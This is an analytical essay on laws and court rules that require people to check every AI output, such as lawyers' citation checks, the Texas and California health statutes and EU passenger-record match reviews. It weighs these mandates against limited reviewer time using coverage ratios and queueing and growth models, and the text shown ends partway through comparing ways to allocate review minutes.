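# Blanket verification mandates and reviewer capacity in human oversight law

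## Human oversight duties and the terms for comparing them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct or stop an automated system. Laws, court rules and workplace policies require it in different forms. Some require a person to check every output before anyone relies on it. Others require closer checking where a mistake would do more harm, or require testing of the system instead of its individual outputs. All of these forms take time from people qualified to judge the work, and every organisation has a limited amount of that time.

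### One office and its vocabulary

In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system drafts 1,000 decisions a day, and five caseworkers must approve every draft before the letter goes out. Some real offices are close to this. Nevada's employment agency was rolling out a Google-run tool for unemployment appeals in March 2026, according to the Arab Times' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026). The tool writes the ruling and a state employee checks it. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* reports that a person needs three hours on average to review a hearing and write it up, while the AI needs no more than five minutes.

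The imaginary office works under a *blanket verification mandate*, or blanket mandate, which requires a person to check every item in a class of outputs, whatever its individual risk. A draft that renews an unchanged claim needs the same approval as a draft that ends a family's only income. *Risk-tiered oversight* would treat the two differently, because scrutiny increases with the likelihood and severity of harm. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines risk by the same two factors (European Commission, *Article 3*). A risk-tiered office might send every termination to a senior caseworker and check only a sample of the renewals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a mixed form, with individual approval for decisions above a set value or involving vulnerable people, alongside monitoring and aggregate review.

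The Act also distinguishes the *provider*, which develops or markets an AI system, from the *deployer*, which uses it. In this case, the software company is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer. An authority that builds a tool for its own use can be both. The deployer decides how many people check a draft, but how easy the draft is to check depends largely on the provider.

*Reviewer capacity* is the qualified review time available in a period. If each of the office's five caseworkers can spend six hours a day on the queue, the office has thirty hours, or one minute and 48 seconds for each of the day's 1,000 drafts. *Review depth* is how thoroughly a person checks one item, measured by the time a competent check takes. If it takes twelve minutes to open the claimant's file, confirm the income figure and read the rule that the draft applies, a day's drafts need 200 hours. The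 *coverage ratio* is reviewer capacity divided by the time needed to check every item at the required depth, which here is 30/200, or 0.15. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the same ratio as C/(VL), where C is capacity, V is the volume of outputs and L is the time per item, and argues that substantive review of everything is possible only while VL does not exceed C. Time is a rough measure of depth, since a tired caseworker can spend twelve minutes on a draft and check nothing, but it is the one measure that an office can compare directly with its staffing.

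When the ratio is below one, either some drafts go out unreviewed or each gets a thinner check. A blanket mandate forbids unreviewed drafts, so an office that must also clear its queue every day can only make its checks thinner. The thinnest checks amount to *rubber-stamping*, which means approving an item without an examination that could have led to a different result. An examination can meet this standard without changing the result. A caseworker who approves 998 drafts out of 1,000 may have examined every one with care, if the drafts were good. A high approval rate therefore proves nothing by itself, and legal tests of real review have to rely on other evidence.

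*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* illustrates it with a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. Although the robot had malfunctioned earlier, every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of taking a clearly marked safe route. Daly, a sceptic of the Nevada scheme quoted in Carson Now, expects a milder effect: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

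Automation bias and rubber-stamping can occur separately, though in practice each makes the other worse. A reviewer can over-trust the machine without being short of time, or thoroughly distrust it and still rubber-stamp its drafts because the queue allows only 108 seconds for each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) work faster than their overseers can follow. Reviewers over-trust the output, repeated approval requests wear them down, and the condition can go unnoticed for a long time before anything visibly fails.

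A *seeded error* is a known mistake placed in the review queue to measure whether reviewers catch it. If the office manager adds forty drafts with a wrong household income to the week's queue and caseworkers send back ten, they are catching a quarter of such mistakes, regardless of how many approvals the log records. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly argues that an evaluation of oversight should record detection, the quality of interventions and the time they take, not merely that an approval button exists.

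Scholars disagree about whether oversight must work to count as oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it by its aim, as a deliberate activity meant to reduce risks sufficiently, and assess its effectiveness separately, by how much it reduces harm. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define an overseer more strictly, as someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor and intervene, so a person who clicks "approve" on every decision without judgement does not count. The broad usage suits an inquiry into whether oversight duties work, since the strict one would partly answer that question by definition.

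### Four questions that separate one duty from another

Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, analyzed the oversight duty in the draft AI Act by asking what people must oversee, when, and who must do it. Comparing duties across professions requires slightly different questions: what the person checks, when, what act counts as a check, and who is accountable for an error that gets through.

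Human oversight duties differ most in what a person checks, which may be each output, each item that a filter has flagged, or the system as a whole. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on a particular patient, from systemic oversight, as when a designer watches a model's performance drift over many cases and eventually retrains it. Checking outputs can stop a particular error before it reaches a particular person, but it is poor at revealing patterns. A caseworker who sees 200 drafts a day has little chance of noticing that the system refuses one group of claimants slightly too often. Checking the system can reveal that pattern, but, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out, it detects individual harm late. Twice as many drafts need twice as many hours of output checking, whereas the work of testing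 a system depends mostly on the system's complexity and how often it changes.

Reviewing only flagged items saves time, but its quality depends on the filter, because no reviewer sees the errors that the filter misses. Which errors a reviewer can catch also depends on what the reviewer sees. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* gives the example of a user who approves an AI agent's overall plan but cannot catch a mistake in one of the agent's detailed commands, and an operator who sees every command but may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

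Baum and Laux define the timing of oversight by whether a person can intervene before the output takes effect. Decisions held in a batch overnight until someone releases them are still checked beforehand, while a review of yesterday's log can only improve later decisions. They also distinguish a gate, where nothing happens until a person acts, from a switch, where the process runs by default and a person may interrupt it. The difference is large for an office short of time. Overload at a gate shows up as a backlog or hasty approvals, but overload at a switch may leave no trace, because outputs that nobody looked at go out just like the rest.

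Checking a draft can mean looking it over for anything odd, verifying its statements against a source, or deciding the case afresh and comparing the results. In the benefits office, these might take one minute, twelve minutes and, going by the Nevada figure, three hours. With the same staff and queue, the coverage ratio would then be 1.8, 0.15 or 0.01. A rule worded only as "a person shall review" does not specify which kind of check is required.

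Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, show how people fill the gap. They asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that grades student tests, with a sample solution to hand and 20 minutes for two exercises of 41 answers each. That is just under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often set about checking every single test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They thought better of approaches that concentrated on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. (It was a design workshop, so the result concerns how the task felt and not how many errors anyone caught.)

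The final term of comparison is whether the reviewer, the deployer or the provider answers for an error that review misses. Htin describes the human in the system as a "liability sponge" and cites a 2018 collision in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian. The company settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Under a blanket mandate, personal liability gives reviewers a reason to check carefully, but a deployer whose reviewers absorb the blame has less reason to hire enough of them.

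### Three duties and one phrase

Three familiar duties come apart once the four questions are put to them.

| Duty | What the person checks | When | Required act | Who answers for a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer checking citations | Each output | Before use | Verify against an authoritative source | The lawyer |
| Bank validating a credit model | The system | Usually before first use, then by monitoring | Test the design and compare results with outcomes | The bank |
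| Operator able to stop a machine | The system as it runs | During operation | Watch, and intervene if needed | Often unsettled; blame may fall on the operator |

The lawyer's duty appears in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a ruling by the English High Court on lawyers who put false material before the courts after actual or suspected use of AI. One filing cited a nonexistent housing case, *El Gendi*, with a citation number that belongs to a dispute about a charity's business rates. Looking up the number in a database of judgments would have exposed the invention, while reading the filing carefully probably would not have. Lawyers who skip that lookup risk sanctions ranging from public admonition and costs orders to contempt proceedings.

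A bank can validate a credit model without reviewing each applicant's score before a decision is made. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US agencies issued in April 2026, calls for objective experts to examine the model's design and compare its outputs with real-world results. Each bank remains responsible for managing its own model risk, but the guidance sets no enforceable standards and does not cover generative AI.

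Baum and Laux describe an operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots through a dashboard and camera feeds. Nobody approves each movement. For high-risk systems under the EU AI Act, the European Commission's *Article 14* text calls for a "stop" button or a similar procedure, but a button helps only if the operator has time to use it between the first sign of trouble and the harm. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, cite sixteen known instances in which Tesla's Autopilot switched off less than one second before impact, leaving the driver formally in control but able to do almost nothing.

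Policy documents commonly describe such arrangements as having a "human in the loop", and the phrase can cover all three. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies it to people who take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output or making decisions, which the lawyer, the validator and the operator all do in some way. Crootof and colleagues limit it to a person involved in a single, particular decision, which excludes the bank's validator. Baum and Laux limit it further, to a person whose contribution is necessary for any output to take effect, and only the lawyer meets that definition. A statute that requires a human in the loop without defining the phrase might therefore require a source check on every item or only a red button on the wall.

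Crootof and colleagues find that the law rarely specifies the human's role. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, bearing responsibility and slowing a process down. People need different resources for different roles. Someone who bears responsibility needs authority over the outcome, while someone correcting errors mainly needs time to find them.

The matter has become pressing because the supply of AI work can expand like an industrial process, while people still have to do the oversight. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes this imbalance. As an example of the speed, Naito reports that patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, a surge that the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting.

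The first question is whether a blanket mandate can work when reviewers have limited time, and under what conditions. The second is whether a mandate that nobody has time to carry out causes rubber-stamping, or whether the same caseworkers would approve the same drafts unexamined even if they had enough time. Finding many unexamined approvals in an overloaded office is not enough to answer the second question, because automation bias would produce such approvals too.

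## Rules that require every output to be checked, and the case for them

Few real blanket mandates are as simple as the one in the imaginary benefits office. Legislators and judges nearly always leave open either which outputs the duty covers or how closely the reviewer must check them, and those gaps largely determine how much reviewer capacity the duty uses.

### The wording of the duties

Lawyers in American federal courts had a duty to check their filings long before they had language models. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who files a paper, lawyer or not, certifies after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" that its legal contentions rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The duty covers every filing, but the amount of checking it requires depends on the circumstances. Judge P. Kevin Castel applied the rule in *Mata v.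 Avianca* (2023), the best-known early case, and imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. As Hicks recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026), the judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", and appeals courts now quote that line to lawyers.

Some judges spelled out the check in standing orders, which apply to every case before them. Judge Brantley Starr, in northern Texas, issued one in 2023 that made lawyers who used AI for drafting certify that a person would check the language against print reporters or traditional legal databases. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a certification rule for its whole territory but declined to adopt one, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit,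 on the west coast, suspended lawyers who had filed fabricated material and required only their firm to file certificates, for two years. The American Bar Association's ethics opinion on generative AI is closer to risk-tiered oversight, since how much verification it calls for depends on the tool and the task.

The English duty is firmer. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court held that lawyers who research with AI must "check the accuracy of such research, by reference to authoritative sources", before they use it professionally. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on a colleague's AI research or on an internet search. The court made no exception for minor points or for tools with a good record.

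American states have been adding their own rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a 2026 amendment, apparently to Florida's court rules, under which filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". California's rule 10.430 required any court that lets its staff or judges use generative AI for court work to adopt a policy by 15 December 2025. The policy must require reasonable steps to verify AI material and correct its errors. California's Senate Bill 574, as the state Senate passed it in January 2026, would go further and bar lawyers from filing any citation they had not personally read and verified. With a database, a lawyer can confirm in a minute or two that a case exists, but reading it might take half an hour, so two rules about the same citation can differ more than tenfold in the time they require.

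Texas applied the idea to medicine with Senate Bill 1188, in force since 1 September 2025. The law lets a health care practitioner use AI for diagnosis, including treatment suggestions based on the patient's record, provided the practitioner "reviews all records created with artificial intelligence" in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. The word "all" makes this a blanket mandate. Because the condition is part of a provision on diagnostic use, lawyers could argue over whether it covers an AI-written visit note that suggests no diagnosis. The statute also doesn't set how thorough the review must be. A doctor who skims the note and a doctor who compares it line by line with a recording of the visit could both claim to have reviewed it.

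California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity, and that person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. This requires more than the Texas law does, because the reviewer must decide the case and consider specific information. But it may cover fewer cases, because an insurer could argue that software may approve requests by itself. The explicit ban covers only denials, delays and modifications, although the sentence that reserves determinations to professionals contains no exception for approvals.

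European Union law imposes related duties. For example, two people must verify certain biometric matches, and a human must make any decision to close a platform worker's account.

### Why anyone would want everything checked

A rule that lets reviewers skip some outputs needs a way to choose which ones without checking them first. Defenders of blanket mandates doubt that this is possible, because AI errors turn up where nobody expects them and a single one can have serious consequences. The court record gives them some support. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) traces incidents to all the common chatbots, to research tools from the big legal publishers, and even to Grammarly, which many people use only for proofreading. The American cases involving lawyers are spread across ordinary work. Vaquill counts 135 contract disputes, 76 tort claims,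 68 civil rights cases and 61 employment cases. Specialist tools also make errors. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering. Those rates are old for this technology, but in April 2026 the Sixth Circuit warned lawyers that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers.

Unpredictable errors, however, are as much a problem when every draft is checked only in part as when some drafts are skipped. A caseworker with 108 seconds for a twelve-minute check has to leave out most of it on every draft and guess which parts are safe to omit. If nobody can reliably guess which drafts contain errors, nobody can reliably guess which parts of a draft contain them either. The unpredictability of errors is therefore a reason for a blanket mandate in an office that has time for full checks,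 and a reason to hire more people or produce fewer drafts in an office that doesn't.

It also overstates how unpredictable errors are. Errors that look random one by one may still be more common in some groups of outputs, or easy for a machine to find. The Free Law Project, the non-profit for which Hicks writes, runs a service that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it cannot find. A lawyer who uses it still has work to do on the citations that pass, but no longer needs to treat every citation as equally likely to be invented.

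Another argument for checking every output is that a serious decision against someone should respond to that person's circumstances. A patient whose insurer refuses a treatment may accept that mistakes happen and still object that nobody considered the case. A system built from other people's cases may miss what is unusual about this one, and only someone who opens the file can notice the omission and take responsibility for it. California's legislators plainly had this in mind, since SB 1120 also forbids insurers' tools to base a determination solely on a group dataset. High average accuracy does not answer the patient's objection, and neither does sampling, because a patient whose file falls outside the sample still gets no individual attention.

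This seems the best reason for a blanket mandate, but it applies only to decisions that go against people, while the mandates cover every output. Nobody has a grievance because software renewed an unchanged claim without a caseworker reading it, and time spent checking renewals leaves less for checking terminations. The argument also depends on the caseworker actually considering the case. If the caseworker signs without looking, the claimant gets a letter with a person's name on it and may wrongly conclude that someone weighed the case, which could discourage an appeal.

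Defenders of these rules argue that if people have a right to individual attention, a deployer whose reviewers are short of time must pay for more reviewers or automate less. This argument is persuasive against an insurer that chose how many refusals to automate, but it is harder to make against a benefits agency that must answer every applicant by a legal deadline and cannot set its own budget.

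A blanket mandate is also easier for regulators to enforce. Under risk-tiered oversight, an inspector who finds an unchecked item must first determine whether the deployer put it in the right tier. The deployer assigns the tiers and usually saves money by rating items as low-risk. If the duty covers everything, any unchecked item is a breach, and the inspector doesn't need to assess its tier. With fabricated citations, for example, the filer can dispute very little once the opposing lawyer cannot find the case in any database.

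Much of that ease comes from the courtroom and would be lost if the rule were applied elsewhere. In court, the source is public, the other side has a strong motive to look it up, and a judge reads the same page. These extra readers still sometimes fail. In May 2026 Georgia's supreme court vacated a trial court's order in *Payne v. The State*, a case that the main database of such incidents attributes to a prosecutor and a judge. In a Texas clinic, no opponent reads the AI-written note looking for faults, and the signature in the log is the same whether the doctor reviewed the note carefully or not at all. An inspector can easily enforce the signing, but to enforce the review would need evidence of what the doctor compared, or at least for how long.

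Finally, a checking duty makes each output more expensive to use, so producers use fewer of them. AI has made text almost free to produce, but much of the harm from its errors falls on the people who receive it. By the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), judges were complaining that invented citations distracted them from the merits of their cases. Suppose an output is worth v to its producer and costs g to generate, and that a check takes L hours of a reviewer paid w an hour. Without a duty, the producer uses every output for which v is greater than g, which is nearly all of them. With a duty, the producer uses only those for which v is greater than g + wL. For example, a lawyer who must read every case that the software suggests will probably cite eight of them instead of all 28.

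On this view, a blanket mandate is partly meant to slow an office down, and if five caseworkers cannot check 1,000 AI drafts a day, the office should not be issuing that many. None of the other arguments addresses the capacity problem as directly.

A checking requirement restrains AI use only among people who actually do the checks. For someone who skips them, the expected cost is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. Among the 158 American lawyer cases in which Vaquill found a sum of money above one dollar, the median was $3,000. If a check would take two hours that a lawyer values at $300 each, skipping it saves $600. On money alone, the lawyer comes out ahead whenever the chance of getting caught is below one in five. Lawyers may also fear suspension or losing clients, but only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries record a professional sanction. The requirement therefore most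 restrains conscientious lawyers, who might have used AI sensibly anyway.

Reading a cited case takes as long when the software is right 99% of the time as when it is right 70% of the time, so a deployer that buys the better product saves no time on checking. The duty also discourages the use of some outputs that would have been useful, for instance to a person who cannot afford a lawyer and has no practical way to verify a legal argument.

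### Citations that anyone could look up

Invented citations keep appearing in court filings, even though filings ought to be an easy case for a blanket mandate. A brief contains perhaps a few dozen citations, each has a public source, and the person who signs it risks losing a licence. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), up from 712 at the end of 2025.

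Most of these cases involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, as Hicks notes. Vaquill counted 4 US entries involving a lawyer in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached its hundredth suspected or confirmed British case in October. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite standing orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses.

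One of the latest British examples came before the High Court, which had also decided *Ayinde*. According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search. By then, lawyers had known for more than a year that they must check such sources.

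The total does not measure how often the duty fails. Charlotin includes only decisions that discuss the AI use in more than a passing reference, and does not try to track every false citation. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings had every citation properly checked, but the number must be large if, as Hicks reports from a survey, 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work in 2026. Charlotin thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

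New cases have also been falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. The fall may turn out smaller than it looks, because the last figure covers little more than half a quarter and recent decisions take time to reach the database. Charlotin largely credits better AI tools, but penalties were growing in the same period, and case counts alone cannot separate the two causes. Measuring the effect of the duties themselves would require comparing similar courts with and without them.

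Lack of time cannot be the whole reason why lawyers file invented cases. At a minute or two per lookup, checking thirty citations takes an hour at most, and a lawyer who has days to write a brief has far more time than that check requires. Some lawyers evidently skip it anyway, perhaps because an invented citation looks exactly like a real one.

Others do check, and miss the error. In May 2025 a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, the firm defending the AI developer Anthropic in a copyright suit by music publishers, had to explain to a federal court in California how a false reference had got into an expert's declaration. The legal team had used Claude, Anthropic's model, to format a citation to a real article, and the result had the right publication, year and link but the wrong title and authors. The team's manual citation check missed this mistake, as well as wording errors that the formatting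 had introduced elsewhere. A checker who follows such a link finds a real article on the right subject and can easily stop there.

Even a direct warning does not guarantee a deeper check. In January 2026 the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, told the court that the other side's brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The opposing lawyer admitted the next day to revising the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. In an earlier Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that the cases were supposed to support. The court called it a coverup, and the financial consequences came to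 $110,204.38, the largest sum in Vaquill's count of American lawyer cases.

In both disputes the lawyers corrected the visible sign of the error but not the error itself. Hicks sorts mistakes by how they can be caught. A database lookup exposes an invented case, but only a careful reading shows whether a real case supports the point. A citator, a tool that tracks how later courts treat a decision, shows whether a court has overturned it. Only a lawyer who knows the client will notice an unnecessary concession in a brief. Hicks cites new research in which even the strongest models sometimes made such concessions, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

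As AI tools improve and invent fewer cases, the errors that remain are the ones that take longest to find. Better AI could therefore make the duty to verify more time-consuming, because a meaningful check may require a lawyer to review each citation in more depth, even though there are fewer mistakes to catch.

### Every match on the passenger list

The European Union has run a blanket mandate at a much larger scale since 2018. Passenger name records (PNR) contain the information travellers provide when they book, such as itinerary, contact details, payment and baggage. Under the EU's PNR Directive of 2016, airlines send these records to a Passenger Information Unit in each participating country. Software compares them with police databases and with preset criteria, such as a last-minute ticket bought with cash on a route drug traffickers often use. Article 6(5) requires a person to review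 every positive match individually before the unit passes it to the police or another competent authority.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) gives figures for two years, as shares of all passengers whose data the units collected. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Year | Flagged by software | Passed on or confirmed after review | Share of matches dropped |
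|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.25% | 0.04% | 84% |
| 2019 | 0.59% | 0.11% | 81% |

In 2019, the software flagged 590 of every 100,000 passengers. Reviewers forwarded 110 of those matches and dropped the other 480, about four in five. A typical false match is a traveller who merely has the same name as someone on a watch list.

The duty is feasible mainly because software first reduces the number of passengers to review. Reviewers must check every automated match, but not the 99.41% of passengers who did not match. Reviewing every passenger would have meant about 170 times as many reviews in 2019. Records also arrive 24 to 48 hours before departure, so reviewers can finish before the passenger reaches the border. They have a fairly concrete question to answer, and can often settle it by comparing two records. The units set the criteria together with the police and other authorities, which gives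 them some control over how many matches they will have to review. The imaginary benefits office has no such control, since every applicant must receive a decision.

Unfinished work also has different consequences in the two settings. A unit may not pass on a match that nobody has reviewed, so an overloaded unit ought to let passengers through unchallenged. That could be dangerous if one of them is a real suspect, but it spares innocent travellers the consequences of a staff shortage. In the benefits office, a family waits for its money until someone reviews the draft.

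The figures show that reviewers were not simply approving the software's output. Matches per passenger more than doubled between 2018 and 2019, and the share that reviewers dropped hardly changed. This is only modest evidence that the extra work did no harm, because the Commission does not say how many reviewers there were or how long they spent on each match, and countries were still connecting airlines to their systems at the time.

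The figures also cannot show whether reviewers dropped the right matches. A reviewer who has learned that most matches are false could dismiss them without looking, which is a form of rubber-stamping even though the term normally refers to approval. On the 2019 figures, a reviewer who dismissed everything would agree with the actual outcome 81% of the time and would miss every genuine suspect. To rule this out, someone would have to re-examine a sample of dropped matches or plant known errors in the queue. Information is also limited on the matches that reviewers forwarded. Staff in some countries told the Commission that police and other authorities rarely reported back on the results, citing confidentiality, data protection and ongoing investigations. The figures do not cover suspects whom the software never flagged.

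The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) relied on the same figures when it ruled on the Directive in a case brought by the Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains. The judges wrote that at least five out of six matches in 2018 and 2019 were found incorrect on individual review. That fits 2018, but the 2019 figures are closer to four in five. The judges also treated dropped matches as incorrect, which assumes the reviewers were right. They still upheld the system, reasoning that its suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification" by people.

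The judges relied heavily on the reviewers, so they specified what a review must involve. Each country must ensure that its unit sets objective review criteria, clear and precise enough for staff to verify whether the match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime and whether the automated processing was free of discrimination. Staff must document their reviews. If a review finds nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, the unit must not pass the match on. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) repeats this point for national authorities. Where the human and automated results differ, the authorities must give preference to the human result. These rules give an auditor far more to work with than the Texas duty to review all records, because the auditor can check a reviewer's written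 reasons for errors instead of having only a signature.

The judges also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention. They were concerned that such systems may be too opaque for anyone to understand why a particular passenger matched, which would make the individual review redundant. A reviewer can check whether a traveller paid cash for a last-minute ticket on a smuggling route, but has nothing to check if the program gives only a score. Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, concludes from this that human review cannot solve every problem with opaque systems.

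Critics think the ruling still relies too much on reviewers. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, from a network of digital rights groups, objects that the judges accepted error-prone suspicion of travellers because a manual review follows. The objection is fair as far as privacy goes, because a traveller whose match a reviewer correctly drops has still had an official look through the booking for signs of terrorism or serious crime. At the 2019 rate, that happened to about one passenger in 200.

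## Reviewer capacity and the arithmetic of review time

The passenger data units have a filter that keeps their workload manageable. An office that must answer everyone who applies has none, so it has to meet Naito's condition for substantive review in some other way:

V × L ≤ C

As before, V is the number of items, L the time per item and C the reviewer time available.

Suppose the imaginary benefits office buys better software, which cuts a full check from twelve minutes to six. Its five caseworkers still have 1,800 minutes a day for 1,000 drafts. The coverage ratio doubles to 30%, but fully checking every draft would take 6,000 minutes, or 17 caseworkers. If 20 of the drafts are wrong and a full check catches 90% of errors, even 17 caseworkers would miss two errors a day. These numbers, and everything calculated from them below, are illustrative.

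In practice C has to be somewhat larger than V × L. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies the standard mathematics of waiting lines to AI-assisted work. When tasks arrive at random intervals, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is load divided by capacity. That factor is 9 when reviewers are busy 90% of the time and 99 when they are busy 99%.

L can also rise without any change in the rules, because longer outputs take longer to check. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, consider a reviewer who never misjudges a claim, checks five randomly chosen claims in each document, and passes the document if all five are true. Half the documents are sound and half contain two false claims. If each document has 10 claims, a document that passes has an 82% chance of being sound. With 80 claims, the chance drops to 53%, barely above the 50% before any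 check. To keep it at 80% or higher, the reviewer must check 5 claims out of 10 or 40 out of 80. An office whose software starts to write longer letters therefore needs more reviewer time for the same number of letters.

### When load grows faster than staff

In *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), Naito had already argued that oversight becomes nominal once AI output exceeds what people can process. The later paper works out when that happens. Suppose the load, V × L, grows at a compound rate g, while capacity grows linearly, by the same number of hours each year. Let s be the initial ratio of capacity to load, and a the yearly addition as a fraction of initial capacity. Load catches up with capacity after t years, where

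(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at)

The load grows by a fixed percentage each year, while capacity grows by a fixed amount, so for any positive g the load eventually exceeds capacity, however large s and a are. For example, an office that starts with twice the capacity it needs, and whose load grows by 30% a year, runs out of capacity after 3.9 years if it adds a tenth of its original staff each year, or after about five and a half years if it adds a fifth.

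Single large investments gain surprisingly little time. At 30% growth, doubling an otherwise fixed capacity postpones the problem by ln 2/ln 1.3, or 2.6 years. If the benefits office doubled its staff to ten, coverage would rise from 30% to 60%, then fall back to 30% in 2.6 years. Permanently removing 95% of the load would postpone the problem by 11.4 years. Slowing the growth is more effective, since halving the rate from 30% to 15% nearly doubles the time left. This is Naito's argument for limits on submissions.

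The result is meant for settings that meet four conditions: errors can do severe or irreversible harm, no mechanical test can establish that an output is correct, a human reviewer or the deploying organisation is accountable for errors, and the group of people who can submit material is open. Naito's examples are patent examination, court filings and peer review. The result does not cover a hospital whose fixed staff use AI for diagnosis, because the volume of work there follows a caseload that the hospital controls.

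Naito's result only partly fits the benefits office. AI might make it easier to apply or appeal, and claims could rise steeply for a few years. But a region has a limited number of families who could claim, so compound growth would have to stop. The office is short of time today, but the result gives no strong reason to expect the shortage to worsen indefinitely.

The mathematics is elementary, as Naito says, but the growth rates are doubtful. Naito calls the inequality an "uncalibrated hypothesis" about institutions. There is fairly good evidence that volume is growing. Researchers who adopted language models increased their preprint output by between 23.7% and 89.3%, though these were one-time increases, not yearly rates. Mathematics submissions to the preprint server arXiv were 33.5% higher in January to August 2026 than in the same months of 2025. There is no direct evidence that the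 time needed to review each item is also growing.

The assumption about capacity is more open to challenge. Hiring may well be linear, but tools that help reviewers could improve at a compound rate, and in Naito's own equations load never overtakes capacity if capacity starts ahead and grows at least as fast. Naito replies that a person who answers for the result must also verify the AI verifier. This reply is strong where checking the verifier takes about as long as checking the output, but weaker where an office can plant errors and measure how many the tool misses, since that work need not grow with the number of drafts.

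Some tools already reduce the load considerably. Nie and Ye (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a system that searches AI-generated solutions for errors before an expert sees them. Set to reject no more than 5% of valid solutions, it cut the number of invalid solutions that experts had to review by 52% on one test set and 34% on another. A trained version cut that number by 83% and 41%. In Naito's terms, a filter that permanently halves the load gains the same 2.6 years as doubling the staff, so the tools would have to keep improving to change the outcome.

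### Three ways to spend 1,800 minutes

On any particular day, the office has to decide how to use its 1,800 minutes of review time, whatever the growth rate. It could spread them over all 1,000 drafts, fully check 300 chosen at random, or fully check the 300 that look most likely to be wrong.

Spreading the time across all the drafts gives each one 1.8 minutes. To estimate how many errors that catches, it is convenient to assume that each further minute catches the same fraction of the errors still undetected, which makes the early minutes the most productive. Bartolucci and Vivo use a similar curve but also allow for errors that no amount of review would catch. If six minutes catch 90% of errors, the probability of catching a given error within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/2.61). At 1.8 minutes the probability is 50%, so the office catches about 10 of the day's 20 errors.

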